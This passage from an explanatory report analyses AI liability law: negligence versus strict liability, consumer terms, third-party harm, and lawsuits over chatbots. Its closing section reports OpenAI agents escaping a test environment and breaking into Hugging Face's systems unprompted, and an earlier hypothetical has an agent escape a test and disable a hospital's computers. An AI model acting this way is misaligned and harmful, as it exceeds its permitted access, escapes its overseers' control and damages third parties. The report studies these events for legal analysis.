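Tsoy does not test this theory against data from companies. Whether spending is judged too high or too low also depends on what counts as a cost. Tsoy compares the market's spending with the level that maximises profits, and with the level that maximises profits plus the benefit consumers get from what they buy. An appendix adds direct harm to consumers. Tsoy does not count harm to strangers separately and excludes catastrophic risks.

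### Moving liability to the provider

A law that makes the provider liable for accidents may not make it more careful. Tsoy analyzes the case where customers pay by the token, the small piece of text in which developers measure use. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from the customers to the provider, the fee rises, but safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same.

The following invented figures, for a million tokens, show why.

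| | Customer bears all liability | Provider takes over $2 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $10 | $12 |
| Customer's expected liability | $3 | $1 |
| Customer's total cost | $13 | $13 |
| Provider's expected liability | $0 | $2 |
| Fee minus provider's liability | $10 | $10 |

The provider passes its expected liability on to the customer through the price, so liability gives it no more reason than before to improve the model. A safer model would reduce the provider's expected liability, but would also reduce the amount it could charge for bearing that liability. Similarly, in Coase's example, the rancher and farmer would reach the same herd size whoever was liable.

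The result requires the provider and customer to negotiate the fee and the customer's safety spending together. Tsoy changes the order of events to allow this, because a provider that may have to pay for accidents will want its customers to commit to some precautions. If the provider could not observe or enforce these precautions, a customer that bore only a third of the accident costs would have less reason to take them. With β equal to 1, Tsoy's formula implies that the customer's target for safety training would fall by about 42%.

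The developer must also be able to adjust the fee to each customer's risk. Anthropic charges the rates on a public price list unless it agrees otherwise with a customer. If a developer charges everyone the same rate, careful customers pay part of the costs that careless ones create, and a customer that improves its precautions gets no discount.

The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds of an accident, and both have to be able to pay for one. Moving liability from a start-up that would go bankrupt to a provider with billions of dollars increases what victims can expect to receive, and so increases the total the two companies can expect to pay. Tsoy's calculations assume that accident costs are small compared with the value of the market, so they are a poor guide to accidents that could ruin a company.

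New liability makes preventing an accident worth more, which encourages safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages that spending. Tsoy finds that spending rises if better training can remove most of the new cost. If it can't, spending may fall, but businesses will also use the model less, so the activity level falls without a rise in the care level.

The ability to pass liability on to customers is therefore a weak argument against making providers compensate strangers who currently receive nothing. Neither the provider nor its customer now bears those strangers' losses. A compensation rule would make the losses a cost of the deal between provider and customer, and it would matter much less which of them pays first.

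### People outside the contract

A developer and its customers can gain by leaving losses to third parties, who have not agreed to the deal, out of their contract. Suppose that the $1bn safeguard in the earlier invented example would save the customers $300m in losses and reduce expected harm to third parties by $4bn. The customers would pay at most $300m more for it, so they and the developer are together $700m better off without it, while third parties are $4bn worse off. Better information about safety would not help, because the companies could know all these figures and still make the same choice.

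Customers may even dislike a precaution that protects strangers. For example, a model that refuses suspicious requests will sometimes refuse legitimate ones, so a business might pay more for a model that refuses less.

Developers' usage rules give outsiders some protection. Anthropic, for example, can ask a customer how it is using the model and suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. That might stop a fraud before anyone loses money. But Anthropic decides whether to act, and the victim of a forbidden use generally has no right to enforce a contract between two other parties.

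A contract between a developer and its customer does not take away an outside victim's right to sue, because liability caps and arbitration clauses bind only the people who agreed to them. If an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account, the stranger can claim the full loss from the developer or its customer, provided the law recognises the claim.

The right of third parties to sue can lead developers and customers to account for their interests in a contract. A hospital that expects patients to sue over a wrong diagnosis will count the likely damages as its own cost. It will pay its supplier more for a safer model, and patients will benefit even though they never dealt with the supplier. Defenders of contract can fairly say that businesses have long handled some third-party harms this way.

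Suppliers have responded to this kind of exposure in copyright. An author can sue a business that publishes AI-generated text too similar to the author's own. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, by the end of 2023 Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering customers protection against intellectual property claims. The offers had exceptions and generally excluded users of free versions. An indemnity only moves the loss from the customer to the supplier, but it gives the supplier a reason to prevent infringement, for example by filtering outputs that copy existing work.

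It is less clear why the standard terms offer nothing similar for cybercrime or physical injury. One reason may be that a developer chooses its training data but has little control over what a customer connects the model to. Customers may also have faced too few of these claims so far to insist on protection.

Customer pressure for safety depends on liability law, because a customer has little reason to demand protection for people who cannot successfully sue it. The pressure also depends on the customer having something to lose. A fraudster who wants to empty bank accounts will not ask for a model that refuses to help. And if a model escapes during internal testing, there may be no customer to demand safeguards.

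### Do consumers consent to unusual dangers?

Individuals who use a chatbot also have a contract with its developer, though they rarely negotiate it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), people agree to the terms by accessing the service and use it at their own risk. Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses from claims that arise from their use of the service.

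OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) treat use of the service as agreement and provide for arbitration. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* reports that OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater, and lists this type of provision on 287 of 352 platforms. A consumer who objected to such a clause would therefore have trouble avoiding it by choosing another service.

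This arrangement is defensible for ordinary mistakes. Anthropic warns that outputs may be wrong even when they look detailed and precise, and that the model's actions may not work as the user intended. A user who knows this can often check an answer more easily than the developer could. Anthropic also says it would not offer the service without these limits, which is believable for a product that many people use for free.

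The same click is much harder to treat as consent to an unusual danger. People can meaningfully accept a risk only if they know roughly what it is and can realistically refuse it. Many users never read the terms. Those who read Anthropic's will learn that the technology's safety is still improving, but little about how likely a serious accident is or how bad it could be. Users would not learn from a warning about inaccurate answers that an agent might break into another company's computers.

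The risk can also change after a person agrees to the terms. Under Anthropic's terms, anyone who keeps using the service after an update accepts the new version. ConductAtlas reports that a change to OpenAI's terms on 30 September 2026 made users responsible for monitoring their autonomous agents and liable for the agents' transactions. If that is accurate, people who kept using such agents took on a new financial risk, whether or not they noticed the change.

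Anthropic acknowledges in the terms that some jurisdictions do not enforce all of these limits. But even fully informed consent would cover only the user's own risk. A woman who agrees to let an agent put her savings at risk cannot consent on behalf of strangers whose accounts it might empty.

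## Which liability rule gives a developer the right reasons to take care?

How well a developer protects people outside its contracts depends largely on what those people could win in court. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays whenever its system caused the harm. Either rule can lead it to adopt the right safeguards. The rules differ in whether the developer must also pay for harm that good safeguards fail to prevent, and legal scholars disagree about whether it should. To compare the rules, suppose for now that victims can trace the harm and sue, and that the developer can pay in full.

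### The Hand formula

A court applying negligence needs some way to decide what counts as reasonable care. The best-known method comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

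B < P × L

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) takes P to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. In the invented example, the safeguard costs $1bn (B) and cuts the chance of a $500bn disaster from 1% to 0.2%, so P × L is 0.8% of $500bn, or $4bn. Because B is less than P × L, a developer that skips the safeguard is negligent.

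The formula applies to each additional precaution separately. Suppose a second safeguard, also costing $1bn, would cut the chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save only $0.5bn of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would not add it. Some danger therefore remains even when a developer does everything negligence law requires, and in this example it amounts to $1bn of expected harm.

### Why both rules can lead to the same safeguard

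Under negligence, a developer that omits the safeguard must pay for any disaster that follows, which costs it $5bn on average. If it buys the safeguard for $1bn, it owes nothing, even if a disaster happens. Under strict liability, it pays $5bn on average without the safeguard and $1bn with it.

| Developer's net result when the deployment earns $4bn | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
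| No liability | +$4bn | +$3bn |
| Negligence | −$1bn | +$3bn |
| Strict liability | −$1bn | +$2bn |

The developer buys the safeguard under both rules. It does $1bn better under negligence because third parties then bear the expected harm that remains.

The result for negligence depends on the court setting the right standard. If a court mistakenly believed that the safeguard cost $5bn, it would excuse the developer for omitting it, because the safeguard saves only $4bn. The developer could then keep its $4bn and leave third parties with $5bn of expected harm. A court that underestimated the cost of a precaution not worth taking could instead find the developer negligent for omitting it. Shavell adds that a company unsure how a court will judge it may take too much care.

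### Precautions a court cannot see

Some precautions never come up in court. Shavell's example is a construction firm with an old crane. It would be hard to produce evidence that the firm clearly needed a new one, so under negligence the firm may keep the old crane. Under strict liability it would replace the crane if a new one cost less than the accidents it would prevent, because the firm would otherwise pay for those accidents, whatever a court thought of its equipment.

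Much of the work of making an AI model safe is hard for a court to judge. A court can find out whether a developer ran a standard test, but it would have far more trouble deciding whether a researcher should have spent another month on a strange result, or whether different training data would have made the model more honest. Strict liability leaves such judgments to the developer, which knows most about its own system.

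In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Frazier's worry applies mainly to negligence, because a court applying strict liability does not need to know what a reasonable developer would have done.

Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of proving carelessness, at least for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. When courts judge the design of an ordinary car, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the model and the model's overall fatality rate, and they could do the same for a self-driving car. For foundation models, he would also let a jury infer carelessness from a glaring malfunction. He sees some merit in the argument that trials about fault usefully expose how a company behaves. A plaintiff who has to prove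 carelessness will search for internal warnings that managers ignored, and the bad publicity may deter a company more than the damages do.

Such evidence is most useful for decisions that leave a record, such as overruling a safety team to meet a launch date, and much less useful for research that nobody at the company thought of doing. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest where safety depends on discovering new precautions, as it often does with frontier AI.

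### The harm that remains

Now suppose that the deployment earns only $1.5bn. The safeguard costs $1bn and leaves $1bn of expected harm, so society loses $0.5bn overall if the developer deploys with it. Society would lose $3.5bn without it, so the best choice is not to deploy.

Under negligence, the developer buys the safeguard, owes nothing more and makes $0.5bn, so it deploys. Under strict liability, it is also liable for the remaining $1bn of expected harm and would lose $0.5bn, so it cancels the deployment.

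Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence can bring about the right level of care but leads to too much of the risky activity, while strict liability can get both right. For example, a careful driver can still hit a pedestrian, and each extra mile adds to the chance. Under negligence, drivers who always take care never pay for such accidents, so they may drive on a whim even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful, so they drive only when the trip is worth more than the expected harm.

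Liability rules also affect how much customers use a product, through its price. If careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they injure, competition keeps fares too low to cover those injuries, and people take too many taxis. Likewise, an AI developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes despite taking care can charge less, so customers use its model more than they would if the price included that harm.

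The problem is smaller when the victims are customers. A diner who knows the risk of food poisoning will consider it when deciding whether to buy a meal, even if a careful restaurant would owe nothing, so the risk reduces sales. Strangers don't buy the product, so the risk to them doesn't reduce sales in this way.

Shavell argues that if a company stops doing something because it has to pay for the harm, the activity was probably not worth its full cost. This is his answer to critics, who often say that strict liability discourages useful activities. He is right in the $1.5bn case, where cancelling the deployment saves society $0.5bn.

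Victims can also prevent some harm, for example by installing security updates. Under negligence, they bear any losses that occur despite the developer's care, so they have a strong reason to protect themselves. Strict liability gives them less reason to do so, although a court can reduce or refuse damages to a careless victim. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity matters more. With frontier AI it is probably the developer's, since few people could reduce their exposure much by using computers less.

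### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Suppose the same $1.5bn deployment also brings the public $2bn of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. For example, doctors might use the model to find a treatment that helps patients who have never paid the developer. The deployment is now worth $1.5bn to society, but the developer's accounts are unchanged.

| Net result with the safeguard | Earns $4bn | Earns $1.5bn | Earns $1.5bn and brings $2bn of uncaptured benefit |
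|---|---|---|---|
| Society | +$2bn | −$0.5bn | +$1.5bn |
| Developer under negligence | +$3bn | +$0.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| Developer under strict liability | +$2bn | −$0.5bn | −$0.5bn |

Strict liability now leads the developer to cancel a deployment that society would want, while negligence leads it to go ahead. But under negligence the developer also goes ahead in the middle case, where it shouldn't. It ignores both the remaining harm and the benefit it doesn't capture, so going ahead is right only if that benefit happens to be large enough.

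Shavell (2018) accepts that neither rule is ideal when an activity has benefits that the firm doesn't capture. If a blasting firm does $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of uncaptured benefit on each job, it should pay the difference, $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $1,000 too much. Under negligence a careful firm pays nothing, which is $4,000 too little. Negligence would come closer to the right amount if the uncaptured benefit were more than $2,500, half the harm. The choice of rule for AI therefore depends partly on how a model's uncaptured benefits compare with the harm that remains after reasonable care, and both are very hard to estimate.

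Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they receive only some of the benefits. He believes the benefits are large. He regards foundation models as a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internet, and thinks such technologies are especially likely to help people who don't pay for them.

One of his examples is a chatbot that helps doctors and patients with diagnosis. Suppose it suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. Under strict liability the developer pays damages for that death, but it receives little for the patients whose illnesses the chatbot identifies correctly. The developer may therefore leave out the feature, even if it prevents far more deaths than it causes.

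In an 1880 case about a traction engine, an English court replied that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. That is sound if the earnings reflect the machine's full value, but in the third case above, following this rule would destroy $1.5bn of value. Ramakrishnan adds that liability affects much more than whether a developer stays in business. A developer might sell to companies instead of the general public, because some of the public have mental health problems that a chatbot could make worse. It might also train a model to refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine, for fear that one person in a great many will use the answer to overdose.

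### Paying for the benefits separately

Weil argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review. His proposal also includes punitive damages and compulsory insurance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. He suggests separate grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development whose benefits developers don't fully capture. Shavell also recommends combining strict liability with subsidies. In the third case, a $2bn subsidy would turn the developer's $0.5bn loss into a $1.5bn gain, equal to the deployment's value to society.

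Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a general subsidy would not affect how a model responds to particular requests. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $2 for a script that finds weaknesses in a computer network. All but one use it to repair their own systems, and each repair is worth $30 to other people whose data becomes safer. The other buyer uses it to break into a company and does $10,000 of damage. The repairs are worth almost $30,000 to the public, about three times the damage. But under strict liability the developer would earn $2,000 and owe $10,000, so it would make the model refuse everyone. A $1bn annual grant would not change that decision if the developer received it whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for answering this kind of request would help, and an official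 would have to know which kinds deserved one.

This is a serious objection, but negligence has a similar defect. Excusing a careful developer from paying for the harm that remains is also a subsidy, paid for by the people the model injures. It is a crude subsidy because, in the example, it is worth $1bn whether the public benefit is $2bn or nothing, and it would be larger if the model were more dangerous.

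Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims would go without compensation so that other people could keep the benefits. He sees a case for having the government compensate them instead, particularly if AI causes mass unemployment. But he thinks this would be a radical reform, which legislatures should consider separately from tort law.

### Can it be negligent to deploy at all?

Weil makes another argument against a negligence rule in an unpublished July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil writes that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If a developer took every available precaution and its model still did something terrible, a court could not name anything the developer should have done differently.

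Ramakrishnan replies that the developer should not have released the model. A court can treat releasing a system that nobody knows how to make safe as a failure of care, and courts already make similar decisions. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also does not expect a jury to sympathise with a developer that says it had no idea what its model would do. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. Developers have all claimed instead that they took reasonable precautions.

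If courts did judge deployments this way, negligence could give the right answer in all three cases in the table. In the second case, a court would compare $1.5bn of benefits with $1bn for the safeguard and $1bn of expected harm, and find the deployment unreasonable. In the third, it would add the $2bn of public benefit and find the deployment reasonable, so no subsidy would be necessary.

But the court would have to estimate the system's total value to society and the chance of a disaster that no available precaution could prevent. Both are much harder to estimate than the value of one safeguard, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate such a system's benefits. He can reply that courts would need these estimates only for deployments that end in harm, and would have more evidence than anyone had beforehand. However, a developer must guess in advance what the court will decide.

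His reply also works better for the decision to release a model than for how much people use it afterwards. Ramakrishnan agrees that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for choosing a longer, prettier route that adds to the danger for pedestrians. A court seems equally unlikely to blame a developer for cutting its price and doubling the use of a lawfully released model. If the harm rises with use, only strict liability would make the developer take account of the added harm.

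### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. This would avoid many of Ramakrishnan's objections, because developers would not be strictly liable for a mistaken diagnosis or an overdose.

Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is surely on the dangerous side, but part of that ability is finding flaws in complex code, which defenders also need to do. It will also become harder to call such models abnormal as more companies build them, and American courts generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon.

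Shavell considers the second requirement a mistake. He argues that if keeping poisonous snakes and driving cars were equally dangerous to neighbours, it would make more sense to exempt the few snake owners from strict liability than the millions of drivers. By this reasoning, the spread of dangerous AI models would strengthen the case for strict liability.

His argument assumes that the harm one person does not depend on how many others do the same. That is roughly true of snakes but may not be of AI models. If criminals can already choose between ten models that write malware, an eleventh may give them little extra help, and defenders might gain more from it than attackers. Ramakrishnan expects this to happen often as powerful models spread. The first developer to release a dangerous capability could not argue that criminals already had it.

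### When customers misuse a model

The law already holds people liable when they use an AI model to steal. But thieves are hard to find and often can't pay, so it also matters who else could have prevented the theft. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the cheapest cost avoider, and often recommend that this party bear the loss.

With AI, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost is sometimes the developer and sometimes a business between the developer and the user. The developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, notice suspicious patterns across all its customers, and close accounts. A business that builds a payment service on the model knows its own users and decides which accounts an agent can reach. Suppose fraud through this service would cost strangers $1m a year. The business could prevent most of it with identity checks costing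 $100,000, while the developer would need a special $400,000 filter to prevent as much, so it would be better for the business to act.

A strictly liable developer could use its contract to require businesses to make the checks, or charge more to those that don't. Neither would work on an anonymous fraudster who lies when opening an account, so the developer would have to rely on its own safeguards or offer the service to fewer people.

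The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks liability should apply only to products built for particular uses, not to the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he thinks strict liability for all misuse would be absurd. If a model teaches a beginner to program and he later uses that skill to break into a crypto wallet, Ramakrishnan would not hold the developer liable merely for having taught him. He also would not blame the developer if a university carelessly adapted its model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient was harmed, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses, its developer can foresee and insure against a much smaller share of the dangers than the maker of a narrow model can.

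Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which the developer is plainly at fault. A company releases a powerful system without checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses it to write a computer worm that he could not have written otherwise. The company could have prevented the harm, and the owners of the infected machines may have had no way to protect themselves.

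When several parties could each have helped to prevent a harm, placing the whole loss on one of them weakens the others' reasons to take care. A negligence rule avoids this by making each party pay for its own carelessness, but the victim bears the loss if every party was careful. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, examine how lawmakers can influence behaviour by choosing who bears that remaining loss. Lawmakers could split it between the developer and its business customer, for example, giving each some reason to limit a risky use even when neither had been careless.

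### Open weights

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, it can do little to prevent misuse. It has to take almost all its precautions beforehand, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to publish. A business that runs the model for customers can still check who they are, but a criminal can avoid those checks by running the model on his own computer.

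The argument about uncaptured benefits is also strongest here, because the developer gives the model away. Ramakrishnan mentions benefits such as independent safety research, better privacy and less concentration of power in a few companies. Under strict liability, a developer could owe billions of dollars for misuse of a model that had earned it almost nothing. An American government agency reported in 2024 that most specialists thought the benefits of publishing security tools openly outweighed the harms. But Ramakrishnan says it is still unclear whether powerful AI models will help attackers or defenders more.

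Publishing weights can also make an attack harder to trace, because the developer gives up the records of use it could keep if it ran the model on its own computers. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose open release, and that strict liability counteracts this reason less than negligence does.

Some invented figures illustrate his point. Suppose an attack would do $10bn of damage.

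| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that victims can trace it to the developer | 80% | 20% |
| Expected harm | $100m | $200m |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $80m | $40m |
| Expected payment under negligence, if only open release is careless | $0 | $40m |

Open release does twice as much expected harm as closed release, but a strictly liable developer would save $40m by choosing it. Under negligence, the developer would save $40m by choosing closed release, because a court would excuse it for any attack that still happened. Negligence has this advantage only if the court finds open release careless. If the court thought the public benefits justified open release, the developer would owe nothing under either release method, and liability would give it no reason to prefer the safer one.

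## Which frontier AI harms can a victim now recover for in court?

An identifiable victim in the United States can sue a frontier AI developer, and the strongest claims are for death, physical injury and property damage. Claims for lost money or emotional distress alone are much weaker, even when the developer was plainly careless. Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, and California has sued OpenAI over AI agents that broke into another company's computers. Courts have decided very little so far about who is liable.

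### What a victim must prove

In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm.

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because treatment comes too late, the hospital has to replace $2m of ruined equipment, and a pharmacy that receives its orders through the hospital loses $100,000 in sales. The patient's family and the hospital can easily establish that the developer owed them a duty of care, since the harm was a death and damaged property. The pharmacy's claim would probably fail because courts usually refuse to compensate purely economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Judges worry that liability for such losses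 would have no limit, since one accident can cost thousands of businesses money. Ramakrishnan notes that the duty to avoid causing emotional injury is similarly narrow. The hospital's own claim would be less certain if the agent had only erased files, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

To prove a breach, the claimants need evidence that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and give great weight to a company's failure to follow industry standards. Few such statutes cover frontier AI, and its industry standards are new. The company holds the most useful records. The claimants can demand them during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, but they also need experts to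 explain what a better test environment would have looked like, and most of the leading experts work for developers.

A developer cannot excuse itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that a claimant can therefore use voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by an American government agency, to show what was reasonable, even if hardly anyone follows them. But the framework is too general for a jury to determine from it how thoroughly a developer should have isolated a particular test.

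Causation is relatively easy to prove if the developer's logs record what the agent did. It is harder if a criminal used the model to do the harm, because a court may regard the crime as an intervening cause that relieves the developer of liability. Courts now tend to do this only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly warned about serious misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But judges apply the doctrine flexibly. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and states have taken different approaches. One victim of AI-written malware could therefore reach a jury while another victim of the same malware has the case dismissed early.

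The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Courts in English-speaking countries are generally reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to stop another person's crime, so this claim is harder to establish than a claim that the model itself helped the shooter.

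### Product liability and Section 230

A victim may also be able to claim that the AI system was a defective product. American product liability rules vary by state. Some of the rules resemble negligence, while others are forms of strict liability.

Nobody knows how far these rules apply to AI models. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that courts most often treated software as a product only if it was part of a physical object, such as a car. Ramakrishnan says that no state court has clearly settled the matter. Even if a model is a product, the rules normally apply only if the developer sold or distributed it commercially. That would exclude stolen models, many models whose developers published the weights for free, and the agent in the hospital example, which was still being tested.

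Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability directs a jury's attention to the finished product and what consumers expect of it. Much of the danger of frontier AI comes from how developers test and store their models, and much of it threatens people who are not consumers. A model could satisfy every customer even if its developer tested it recklessly. He thinks extending product liability to AI may still be right on balance, but would leave large gaps.

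Developers may have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a social media post therefore usually has to sue the writer, not the platform. Anyone who helps to create or develop information, even in part, counts as providing it. A victim can argue that this includes a chatbot's developer, because its model composes the answers. The developer can reply that the answers derive from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. The victim's argument is stronger if the chatbot composed the harmful words than if it copied them from a website, but the courts have not settled the question. Section 230 would fit the hospital's claim poorly, because that claim is about what an agent did to the hospital's computers, not about anything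 the developer published.

### The chatbot cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important ruling in the chatbot cases. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after becoming obsessed, according to the lawsuit, with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She was not prepared to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The defendants had not relied on Section 230.

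Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as early evidence that when a model behaves outrageously, a claimant will usually be able to get the case to a jury. This case never reached a jury, though. Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases. No court decided whether the app was defective, the companies had been careless, or the chatbot had caused the boy's death. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a settlement creates no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, which slows the development of the law, although the threat of a long lawsuit can still make companies more careful.

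In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged their son to kill himself and told him how. As Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames the boy's misuse, points out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide, and says he told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at age 11. The family's lawyer replied that ChatGPT had acted as OpenAI programmed it to when the boy used it. A jury could accept everything OpenAI said about the boy's history and still find that ChatGPT contributed to his death, because a defendant's conduct doesn't have to be the only cause.

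In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, one of seven suits filed against the company in California in November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Because he was an adult, they cannot argue that OpenAI should have protected a child. Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to late July 2026, cites the complaints in *Raine* and *Shamblin* but no ruling in either, so as far as it shows, the allegations are unproven.

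The people who died in those three cases had used the chatbot themselves, but Suzanne Adams was a third party. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California court, and his estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out the son's estate's suit because of the California one. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

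Other third parties could learn a great deal from the Adams case. Neither OpenAI's terms nor the rule on economic loss blocks the estate's claim, because Adams never agreed to the terms and the claim is for a death. But the estate must show that OpenAI is responsible for a killing that somebody else committed. The California court has combined the case with a dozen others against OpenAI, so a judgment may take a long time.

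Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. States had also begun suing by then. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court may therefore have to decide which of these standards applies to a chatbot.

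### When agents break into other organisations' systems

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on NBC News, says the agents gained access to five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's other models and applications.

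Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. It could seek the cost of investigating the attack, securing its systems and replacing stolen credentials. OpenAI could reply that these are purely economic losses, which are often not recoverable in negligence. Federal and Californian statutes on unauthorised computer access allow a computer's owner to recover such costs, but they require knowing or intentional access. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, so the parties could dispute whether anyone had the required knowledge or intent.

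A California law passed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Claimants must still prove the rest of their case, including the defendant's knowledge where a statute requires it. In a case against OpenAI, they could try to show that its staff knew what was likely to happen and chose not to check.

By the end of September, Hugging Face had not sued. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that the company's chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power instead. If a well-known technology company with an identified attacker finds a lawsuit too burdensome, many smaller victims will too.

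Customers whose datasets the agents reached might also sue, but they would need to show that the access had caused them a loss. A customer who had to notify thousands of people about a leak could show what the notices cost, but one whose data the agents merely copied might have no loss that a court would compensate.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not a victim of the attack, filed the first suit over it, against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission or continuing unsafe development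 practices.

LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue over unlawful business practices if it has itself lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has some support from a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that a doctors' association could sue under the same law after diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. But the law does not allow private parties to recover damages, so even if LASST won an order protecting future victims, Hugging Face would receive nothing from the case. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

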